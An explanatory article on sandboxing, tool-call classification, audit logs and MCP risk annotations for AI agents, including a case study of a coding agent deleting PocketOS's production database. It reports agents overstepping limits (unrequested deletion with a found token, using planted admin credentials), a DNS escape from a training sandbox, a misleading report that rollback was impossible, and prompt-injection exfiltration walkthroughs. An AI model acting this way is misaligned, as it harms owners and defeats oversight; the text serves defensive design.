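# Sandboxing and action classification for AI agent tool use

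## Tool calls, side effects and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until the task ends. Each action is a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with particular arguments. An agent can use tool calls to read files, run shell commands, query databases, send messages and change cloud resources. Action classification sorts these calls by risk and determines which may run. Sandboxing enforces limits on the files, network and system functions a running program can reach. Both adapt older security practices to a program that chooses its steps as it runs.

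The model does not carry out these actions itself. An ordinary program around it, the harness, receives the tool calls and determines whether and how to run them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. Their safety controls vary widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of roughly 100 lines, limits cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex has written policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms.

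### The path of one tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a test fails. The harness sends the model that request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments it takes. The model responds with a structured block that names a tool, such as the one for shell commands, and gives the command that runs the test as its argument. The command has not run yet, because the model never runs anything on its own, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness extracts the arguments, runs the command, and sends the output back to the model along with the conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a final answer instead of another tool call.

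*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes the same exchange in symbols. The model reads a context and emits a proposal $(t, a)$, a tool $t$ with concrete arguments $a$. The harness executes the proposal and appends an observation $o$ to the context. Each tool has an effect type, $\mathit{eff}(t)$, which is Read, Write or Exec. The paper argues that the harness is the natural place to govern effects because it performs them.

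The exceptions are web search, page fetching and some code execution, which Anthropic runs on its own servers. These calls have usually finished by the time the developer's program receives any record of them, so a check in the developer's harness would come too late.

For the rest, a developer can control or record a call at four points: the tool's definition, the decision whether to execute the call, the environment where the tool runs, and the log.

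The definition matters because the model receives only a tool's schema and results, never its code. An email tool that can only save drafts cannot send anything, whatever text the model has read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, counts schemas among the parts of the system that everything else has to trust. According to the survey, a malicious supplier can write a description that steers the model, a schema can omit important limits (a `send_message` tool with no limit on recipients), and the code can drift away from its description over time. Shortening the list of tools gives only limited protection, since each remaining tool can still do everything it could before.

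*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes how the harness can validate a call's arguments, apply written rules or ask a person before execution. Many harnesses also let users attach their own programs, known as hooks, at this point. According to *YUL* (2026), when a hook blocks a call, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result, and the agent can retry with a corrected call. This helps if the call was malformed, but is less helpful if the agent then tries another way to do the same forbidden thing.

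Checking the call also leaves a gap, because the call may start a script that starts other programs, and the harness can neither monitor nor control them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes attackers who exploit this gap to reach a restricted tool through an approved one. Permission prompts ask a person to approve one tool call before it runs, but people who see too many of them start to approve without reading.

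Limits in the environment apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started, but they don't account for the purpose of an action. Surapani and colleagues write that a sandbox may stop a command that would erase the disk, but it cannot determine whether the user's task authorises a particular email. They describe a general trade-off in which checks closer to the model have more information about the task but less power to enforce their decisions than checks closer to the resource. The log doesn't prevent any actions, but without one an operator cannot tell correct refusals from incorrect ones.

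### Observing, changing, repeating and undoing

The simplest way to classify a tool call is by whether it changes anything. An observational action returns information and should leave the system it queries unchanged. A state-changing action creates, alters, deletes or sends something. Web engineers long ago made a similar distinction for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to make requests to servers.

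MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, explains that an HTTP request method is "safe" if the client asks for no change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is safe, though the server may still write to a log or update a counter. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, wrote on a mailing list in April 2002 that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe, so if somebody loses money or property because of one, the implementation is at fault. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it gives a harness little protection, because a "read-only" label on a tool is still a promise by whoever wrote the tool.

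A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. This property exists so that clients can retry requests. A client that gets no reply cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost, but MDN's *Idempotent* notes that it can simply resend the request if the method is idempotent. Every safe method is idempotent, but not every idempotent method is safe. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, classifies GET as both safe and idempotent, and DELETE as idempotent but not safe. The IETF, which maintains the standard, still uses the distinction in a draft that defines a new QUERY method as a safe, idempotent request that can carry content.

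A reversible action is a state-changing action that a known mechanism can fully undo within a known time. The HTTP method registry has no column for reversibility, and HTTP leaves it up to each server. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) defines DELETE as a request to remove the association between an address and what the server provides there. The server may or may not destroy the underlying data, so two servers can return the same success code for the same request even if one kept a recoverable copy and the other kept nothing.

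Four ordinary calls show that the properties come apart:

| Call | Changes state? | Harmless to repeat? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | No | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| Create a draft | Yes | No, a second draft appears | Yes, delete the draft |
| Delete a record | Yes | Yes, the record has already gone | Only if a copy survives elsewhere |
| Send an email | Yes | No, the recipient gets two | No |

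A harness that used idempotence as its test for low risk would allow the deletion, which may destroy the only copy of something, and hold up the draft, which is harmless. The entries also depend on the details of the call and the service. Deleting record 4127 is idempotent, but deleting "the oldest record" is not, because a second call removes a second record. If a mail service holds outgoing messages for half a minute, sending is reversible during that time.

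Observational calls can also cause harm. Reading a file that contains a password puts the password into the model's context, and a later call can exfiltrate it, meaning send it to a destination its owner has not authorised. Fetching a web page can exfiltrate data in one step, because the requested address can contain the data. A shell tool can observe or change things depending on the command, so the class depends more on the call and its arguments than on the tool. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, nevertheless attaches labels of this kind to whole tools.

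### Injected instructions and plain mistakes

Most checks on tool calls guard against prompt injection or ordinary error. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect its actions. This works because the model receives everything as one stream of text. *Authority Is Not a String* classifies the user's request, the system prompt and the user's private settings in a developer's session as trusted. It classifies file contents, command output and project settings that any contributor to the repository can edit as untrusted. Because the model reads both together, the paper treats every tool call as an untrusted request and keeps the record of the agent's permissions outside the conversation.

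Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. On this view, the damage depends much more on how much authority the agent held at that moment than on how clever the hidden text was. Filters and special training make models obey such text less often, but they are poor protection against an irreversible action if models still obey a few percent of the time and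 the attacker can try again.

Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that the danger arises when one context combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside world. They argue that a single sandbox around the agent cannot separate these, because a legitimate step often needs all three. They propose splitting the task into stages with different limits, so that the stage that reads untrusted text has no network access.

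An agent can cause damage without an attacker. If the model picks the wrong directory or misreads which database it has connected to, the command still runs with full authority. NVIDIA's red team ranks indirect prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents, based on its judgement rather than a count of incidents. The ranking matters less for the design of controls than it might seem, because limiting what the agent can reach helps with both injection and mistakes, while a filter for malicious text does nothing about mistakes.

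In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle that a program should have only the privileges its job requires, with no access by default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents routinely do the opposite, inheriting the user's access to files, credentials and the network once installed. The blast radius of an error, meaning the data, systems and people it can affect, then extends to everything the user could have damaged by hand.

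### Kinds of sandbox

To open a file or make a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. How well a sandbox separates a program from the host machine depends largely on which kernel handles those requests.

When an operating system restricts a process, the host's kernel still handles the process's requests but rejects those the rules forbid. On Linux, Landlock limits the file paths and network ports a process can use, and seccomp filters its system calls. macOS has Seatbelt. Wang and Zheng's system combines the two Linux mechanisms. The kernel enforces fixed rules, and a supervisor program handles decisions that must be made at run time, such as whether to allow a connection based on which machine it would reach. The sandboxed program shares the kernel and disk with everything else on the computer, so a gap in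 the rules exposes particular files, and a fault in the kernel can expose all of them, including SSH keys and source code. Wang and Zheng treat the host kernel as trusted and put kernel vulnerabilities out of scope.

A container gives the program its own file tree, process list and network. It doesn't include the user's home directory unless someone deliberately mounts it. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. A kernel bug that one container can exploit endangers the host and every other container, as Ghosh (2026) notes in *Tracekit Box*.

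gVisor puts another kernel in between. It is a user-space kernel, which means that it runs as an ordinary program outside the host's kernel, and it intercepts the sandboxed program's system calls. The host's kernel remains underneath, but the sandboxed program no longer deals with it directly. A fault in gVisor exposes the gVisor process first; to take over the machine, an attacker would normally need a further fault in the host's kernel that is reachable from there. The cost is partly one of compatibility, since Wang and Zheng point out that some build tools depend on fine details of how system calls behave.

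A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel that starts quickly. A fault in that kernel exposes only the guest, the system inside the virtual machine. The guest and host still share the physical hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine. On Linux, this software consists of KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, and a monitor program such as Firecracker, which imitates disks and other devices. A fault in this shared layer can expose the host. Ghosh chose Firecracker partly because it imitates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack. All of these sandboxes add delay, but in Wang and Zheng's comparison, sandboxes with stronger separation do not always take longer to start.

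A separate kernel does not restrict access that the agent legitimately has. An agent in a microVM with a network connection and a production password can delete the production database as easily as one on a laptop. NVIDIA accordingly lists a separate kernel only as a recommended addition. Its mandatory controls block network connections except to known destinations, writes outside the working directory, and all writes to the agent's configuration files, because hooks defined there often run outside the sandbox.

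Network limits can also have gaps. Ghosh cites an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover that path. Ghosh's design gives the microVM no network card and routes every connection through a program on the host. That program can refuse a destination, but it does not check what the agent sends to destinations on the approved list.

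### What an audit trail contains

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what the agent requested, what the system decided, what happened and who was involved. If an agent deleted a database record, the trail would include the user's original task, the identities of the agent and the person it acted for, the tool and its arguments, the rule that matched, the verdict, the name of anyone who approved the call, the time, and the database's response. The trail should also include blocked calls, which have a decision but no result.

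Surapani and colleagues would add provenance, meaning which earlier documents and outputs led to the call. They rate it the most resource-intensive part to record and query. An investigator would need it after a prompt injection, since every other field could look normal. Even the link to a person is often missing. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments, though they qualify the finding with "if representative".

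A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes its digest, so it no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole file could still recompute every later digest, so the chain needs an anchor outside the agent's reach. In Ghosh's system, a separate signing program that the agent's microVM cannot reach decides and signs each entry.

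A signed record can still be incomplete, because the signer can sign only what reaches it. Ghosh acknowledges that programs the agent starts inside the microVM leave no entry of their own unless they cross its boundary. Surapani and colleagues write that a signature can prove that the holder of a key approved a task, but not that a human intended the particular action that followed from it.

A full log creates a privacy risk and becomes a target itself, because it collects personal data, task descriptions and access tokens in one place. Surapani and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive arguments. Ghosh's records include the name of a secret and the host that received it, but not its value.

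## PocketOS, April 2026: an agent deletes a production database

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live database its customers depend on. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, a cloud platform. The account of what the agent did comes mostly from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posted it on X the next day. Railway published its own response within days.

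### The deletion and the recovery

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the environment where a company tests changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume (a virtual disk), though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

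To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string that a program sends with each request to prove it may act for an account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used curl, a command-line program for web requests, to send Railway a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

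The volume held PocketOS's production data. The deletion also erased the volume's backups, because Railway stored them with the volume. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists this among the feature's caveats. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

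Accounts that rely on this first post describe three months of data as lost, but later statements from both sides contradict this. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane wrote that Cooper had told him Railway had recovered the data. Railway's official response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer is "back up with all their data". The data therefore came back about three days after the deletion. Railway claims to have recovered all of it, but Crane's message gives no amount.

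PocketOS could not have counted on getting its data back. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data for events such as hardware failure. But in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), a forum thread from about March 2026, a Railway employee told a customer that the company kept no automatic backups of volumes. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers had no undo they could rely on, so the PocketOS deletion was irreversible when the agent made it, even though the data was later recovered.

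### Where a control could have broken the chain

The agent could not have deleted the volume without the token. PocketOS could have kept the token in a secrets manager, which releases credentials only to approved programs, or a sandbox could have blocked the agent from reading the file that contained it. A read limit might not have worked if the file was in the codebase, which a coding agent usually needs to read. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs the loss from public reports, describes the agent searching the codebase. Even if the file was elsewhere, Cursor's own sandbox might not have blocked the read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user report that the sandbox in Cursor 2.0 let agents read the entire disk, and that an agent printed a file containing a login token for npm, a package registry.

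Other agents have also used credentials they came across. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents limited database accounts and planted an administrator credential in a table. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw the credential, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. Kaya and colleagues made this count after the fact, and the models are far smaller than Opus 4.6, so the exact rates may not apply to it. In the one task designed to test this behaviour, the agents never found the credential, but in 127 trials they tried to guess an administrator account.

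The token the agent found could have been harmless if its scope had been narrower. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a project, and that customers can restrict a project token to one environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious. These scopes answer only part of Crane's complaint, because they limit where a token works but not which operations it can perform. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted a production volume, but a project token for production domains might still have been able to.

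A network limit that blocked Railway's API would have stopped the request, but an agent working on a Railway staging environment may have a good reason to use that API. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which requests to read data and requests to change it usually go to the same address. The operation is in the request body, so a filter that checks only destinations cannot distinguish `volumeDelete` from a request to list volumes.

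A permission prompt in Cursor could have let a person refuse the command. But the command contained only the volume's ID, so a developer who assumed that the ID belonged to staging might have approved it. A model that approves actions for the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode, would have the same problem. Railway was better placed to ask for confirmation because it could look up what the volume was. Crane proposes that services require the user to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email, so that an agent cannot delete it alone. This would be inconvenient for deployment scripts that run unattended and rely on every authenticated request taking effect at once.

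Delayed deletion and separate backups would have let the call through but made the data recoverable. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for volumes that customers deleted from its dashboard, but the API bypassed it. For backups, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now recommends using three methods together:

- snapshots of the volume
- a continuous archive of database changes in a separate storage bucket, which allows a restore to any moment in roughly the last four weeks
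- exported copies that the customer can keep anywhere

According to the guide, only offsite exports survive the deletion of a project or volume. Keeping them under a different credential too would be safest, since an account-wide token might also reach a bucket in the same account.

In February 2026, two months before PocketOS lost its database and backups, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database on Amazon's cloud along with its automated snapshots, according to Kaya and colleagues. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from a snapshot they held internally.

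### Why the written rules did not stop the agent

PocketOS had given the agent explicit rules prohibiting destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane later went through the rules file on camera for *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, a write-up by ServiceNow, which sells software for overseeing agents.

A harness adds rules like these to the model's context as text. They can make a forbidden command less likely, but they don't block it if the model generates it. In this case the harness ran curl, and Railway's server received a valid token and a volume ID. The server had no access to PocketOS's rules and no basis for rejecting the request.

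The rule's wording may have been part of the problem. The rule the agent later quoted to Crane covers destructive commands in git, the version-control program, but the agent had sent a web request to a cloud provider. A broader rule might have made the deletion less likely, though a model can still fail to apply a rule if it has misclassified a production volume as disposable.

That quotation comes from what Crane called the agent's confession. When he asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This may be accurate, but it's weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation from the conversation and the known outcome even if that isn't what led to the action. ServiceNow recommends relying on session logs instead. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* would rate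 the evidence a grade higher if PocketOS had kept records linking the prompt, the agent's plan, the tool call and the credential to what happened to the infrastructure and backups.

Agents can also be wrong about what can be recovered. Kaya and colleagues describe an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025 and then told the user that a rollback was impossible, although the platform's rollback did restore the data.

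### The same request, different consequences

The risk of the agent's request depended almost entirely on the token and the volume ID, so nearly identical commands can have very different results. If the token works only in staging, a request to delete a test volume removes something a developer can probably recreate, and Railway should reject a request to delete a production volume. If the token works across the whole account, a request to delete a production volume can shut down a business.

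A rule that grades `volumeDelete` by its name would therefore be too strict in some cases or too lenient in others. To grade the request accurately, a harness would have to check with Railway what the token permits and what the volume contains. People get this wrong too. For example, antjanlaban had two volumes attached at the same path and picked the one with the production data.

A sandbox on the developer's machine does little to prevent or undo this kind of damage. The deletion was one small outgoing request that changed no local files and needed no unusual system calls. A snapshot of the local disk would not have helped restore the database. The sandbox can keep credentials away from the agent or block the destination, but only before the request leaves. After Railway accepts a valid token, only Railway's own software can limit what the request does.

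### Railway's 48-hour soft delete

Railway changed that software within a week. On 14 April, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described volume deletion as permanent. On 1 May, *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now be soft deletes, as they already were in the dashboard. A soft delete schedules data for removal but doesn't remove it immediately. Railway keeps the volume for 48 hours and emails the owner a link to restore it. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the volume's backups.

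This change lets the owner undo a `volumeDelete`, which was previously irreversible, for two days. It required no change to the agent, its prompt or its token. It protects every caller, including agents whose developers never considered deletion, and it doesn't interrupt unattended scripts, because the API still responds immediately.

The database experiment by Kaya and colleagues suggests that a default like this can matter a great deal. The database system Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. In 432 trials on Cassandra, agents permanently lost none of the rows that the experiment tracked, compared with losses in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. These figures overstate the difference, because in more than half of all the trials with losses, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy. Counting only original rows, the figure for MySQL was 7%. The test setup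 also prevented MySQL's change log from helping with recovery. And the researchers attempted each recovery within seconds of the mistake, whereas a real owner might not notice for days.

PocketOS noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. But if nobody had been watching, a volume deleted on Friday afternoon would have been unrecoverable by Sunday afternoon, before the next working week. Restoring a volume also doesn't undo the outage customers have already experienced.

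The delay does not cover every way to destroy data on Railway. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in May after accidentally replacing a database volume. According to a reply on Railway's forum, the owner could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours, but there was no way to recover a wiped one. An agent with permission to wipe volumes could still cause a permanent loss.

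Keeping deleted data also has drawbacks. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user could not redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards a resource limit.

The API's response can also be misleading. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (August 2026), meirelon reported that Railway confirmed a deletion but continued to list the volume. The user tried five times before learning that Railway had already queued the volume for deletion and would keep it for 48 hours. An agent could make the same mistake and, after several apparent failures, try a wipe instead. Meirelon suggested including the volume's status and the 48-hour delay in the response. An agent would then have the information it needs to stop, and its log would record that the data still existed.

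## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. A program called a server offers a list of tools, and a client inside the agent's harness fetches that list and forwards the model's calls to the server.

The current Model Context Protocol specification lets a tool definition include annotations alongside its name, description and schema (*Tools*, 2026). Annotations are optional properties that describe how the tool behaves, and four of them concern risk. Each of the four is a true-or-false value whose name ends in "Hint" because nothing guarantees its accuracy. The protocol's maintainers explained these hints in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

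| Hint | What it asserts when true | Default | What a client may do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning before the call runs |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
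| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

"Outside" could mean beyond the local machine or beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs. The maintainers consider it safest to treat all external content as potentially untrusted.

None of the hints covers reversibility. The closest is `destructiveHint`, which separates destructive changes from additive ones. An email tool only adds a message, so its developer could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false even though nobody can take the email back. Deleting a Railway volume is destructive, but the owner can now undo it for 48 hours.

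If a developer leaves the annotations out, the defaults describe a tool that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. The defaults are cautious because treating a harmless tool as dangerous only causes an unnecessary prompt, while treating a dangerous tool as harmless may let it delete a database. The hints were also only added in the March 2025 revision of the protocol, so servers written before then have none, and more permissive defaults would have labelled all their tools safe without anyone checking. The drawback is that a cautious client will show many prompts for unlabelled tools. The maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

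### What an untrusted label is worth

The developer who writes a tool also writes its annotations, and the protocol cannot check that they match what the tool does. The March post describes a dispute over this during the review of the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but asked what a client could do with untrusted ones. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

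The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, require clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the official C# library, is closer to Hosmer's position because it tells clients never to base tool-use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

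The defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A client could believe anyone who marks a tool destructive, because a malicious developer gains nothing by doing so. But a client that follows the defaults already assumes the tool is destructive, so the label adds no information. Only labels that make a tool look safer change the client's behaviour, and the client can't accept those from a developer it has no reason to trust.

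The compromise therefore depends on how clients decide which servers to trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels. According to the March post, most clients don't make such distinctions and treat any installed server as trusted. This gives little protection against a malicious server, because the client will trust its labels once a user has been tricked into installing it.

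The maintainers say the hints are most commonly used for confirmation prompts. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent calls `delete_file`, the client can show what the call would delete before it runs. A policy engine, a program outside the model that applies written rules, can also combine the hints with other evidence. But few products go further than prompts. According to the post, no MCP client lets users filter tools by annotation or shows annotations in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users have enabled.

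According to the post, annotations do not help the model resist prompt injection, and a developer can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot exfiltrate data. Many developers of autonomous agents already rely on sandboxing and regard confirmation prompts as friction, while companies that adopt MCP tend to want more annotations than currently exist.

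### How many tools carry labels

Most tools on public servers appear to have no annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 servers at random from 7,258 active servers in the official registry. All 400 were npm packages that run on the user's own machine. Afsar tried to start each server once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations.

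Afsar found that, of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. An earlier, unreleased run had found four servers among 214 that labelled only some of their tools. These results suggest that developers adopt or ignore annotations for a whole server at a time. Some may apply the same labels to every tool without considering each one, but Afsar checked only whether labels existed, not whether they were true.

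When Afsar used the same method on 24 hand-picked, well-known servers, 41.5% of the tools were unlabelled, a smaller share than in the random sample. The random sample covers only locally run npm servers, which make up about 31% of the registry, and servers hosted online may differ. It also leaves out 53 servers that needed credentials. Labels may well matter most on these servers, because a tool that requires a login usually has access to someone's account.

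Labels also need a client that acts on them. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected 1,723 applications from GitHub that connect to MCP servers. They developed categories by hand on a sample, then used a language model to classify the rest. Only 37.2% of the applications had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. The others have no such prompt for `readOnlyHint` to skip or `destructiveHint` to trigger. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but applications can comply with the protocol without following this recommendation.

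Other controls were more common. Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of the applications let users switch servers or tools on and off, and 90.8% logged at least part of what happened during a call. An application without an approval step may still run its tools in a sandbox, so the 37.2% figure doesn't measure how many applications are safe. However, missing approval steps do limit how much the hints can currently achieve through prompts.

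### Whether descriptions match the code

The best available evidence on accuracy concerns the tools' written descriptions, not the four hints. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. The researchers' program paired each tool's name, schema and description with its code and the functions that code called, up to three levels deep. A language model then judged each pair twice, with one prompt asking whether the description and code were consistent and another asking whether they were inconsistent. If the two answers differed, a third prompt decided between them. The researchers used opposite questions because the model tended to miss problems when asked to confirm consistency and to find too many when asked to look for faults.

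The program could compare description and code for 17,030 tools and flagged 1,907 of them as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of the tools it compared and 9.93% of the full set. The flagged tools came from 35% of the servers.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues checked 400 results by hand. They found 8 false alarms among the 200 tools the program had judged inconsistent, and 5 missed cases among the 200 it had judged consistent. The program had judged about 15,000 tools consistent in total, so the same miss rate would mean nearly 400 missed cases. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a rate of roughly 13% of the tools the program compared, though an estimate based on five missed cases is very uncertain.

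About three quarters of the inconsistencies concerned what the tool was for, and the most common problem was a description that listed features the code didn't have. Such a tool may fail at its task but isn't necessarily dangerous. The remaining 24.8% were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data, using excessive resources or sending data elsewhere. These matter more for risk labels, because a developer who forgets to mention a side effect in the description could easily forget it when setting `readOnlyHint`.

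Some of the cases are serious. One tool was described as executing SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database, but its code ran any SQL command and saved the changes. Another was described as requiring the user's approval for each order to a financial exchange, but its code submitted orders immediately. A third was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Because uploading a copy doesn't change the original file, the annotations would indicate the upload to a client only if the developer had set `openWorldHint` correctly or left it at its default.

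### From observing to acting

Labels that separate reading from writing become more important as agents use more tools that write. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model classified each tool by whether it reads data (perception), analyses data (reasoning) or directly modifies something outside the agent (action). As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

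In the study's best-known result, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads, over the 16 months. Among all published tools, only 36.0% were action tools, while 50.6% were perception tools, which read rather than act. Action tools make up a larger share of downloads because the most downloaded servers offer them.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of what agents do. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and the figures exclude servers hosted online. They also count one installation as one use of every tool on the server, even if an agent never calls it. A server for controlling a web browser may have many action tools, so each installation raises the action share even if the agent only reads pages. Stein cautions that the data may mainly show which tools developers are trying out. The rise is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain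 all of it, but the data don't show that 65% of agents' tool calls change something.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, drove most of the rise. These tools are hard to label with MCP hints because a developer sets the hints once for the whole tool. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency is easy to label, but a browser tool can read the news or make a payment. An honest developer has to label it for the worst thing it can do, so a client that follows the label will ask for confirmation before opening a news page.

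### How read-only calls can leak data

A client may treat reading as safe and skip confirmation when `readOnlyHint` is true. Skipping confirmation is unsafe when an agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination that Wang and Zheng warn about. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls it the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email. The agent has one tool that reads email, one that searches the user's private files, and one that fetches web pages. The attack then takes three calls:

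1. The agent reads a message from a stranger. Hidden text in the message instructs it to find the user's latest tax return and then open a page on a particular website, with the figures from the return added to the end of the address.
2. The agent searches the private files, and the tax return enters the model's context.
3. The agent fetches the page. The attacker's server receives the full address, including the figures, and can record it. The attack succeeds even if the page is blank.

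The developers of all three tools can truthfully set `readOnlyHint` to true. The tools don't alter the mailbox, the files or the website, apart from perhaps adding a line to the site's log. The fetch is an ordinary GET request, which the HTTP specification also classifies as safe. A client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run the whole sequence without asking the user. Restoring the user's computer from a snapshot wouldn't help either, because nothing on the computer has changed and the attacker would still have the figures.

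`openWorldHint` helps somewhat, because it should be true for the tool that fetches web pages. A client could ask for confirmation before every open-world call, but an agent doing research on the web may make hundreds of them. A better rule would block open-world calls only after the agent has read something private. The four hints cannot support this rule on their own, because none of them identifies private data. For example, a file search and a calculator can have the same hints, since both can be read-only tools with no outside contact, even though the file search can expose private documents such as tax returns.

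The rule also requires keeping a record of earlier calls, as Strands Box does. The harness has to keep this record because each server receives only the calls meant for it. The maintainers therefore describe risk as a property of the session. Users often combine tools from several servers, and the developer of an email tool cannot know whether a user has also installed one that fetches web pages.

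The March post describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The event supplied the untrusted content, and the code tool gave the agent unrestricted shell access, which is enough to both read private files and send them out. An agent with such a tool is at risk once it reads a single malicious text, whether the tool came through MCP or was built into the harness.

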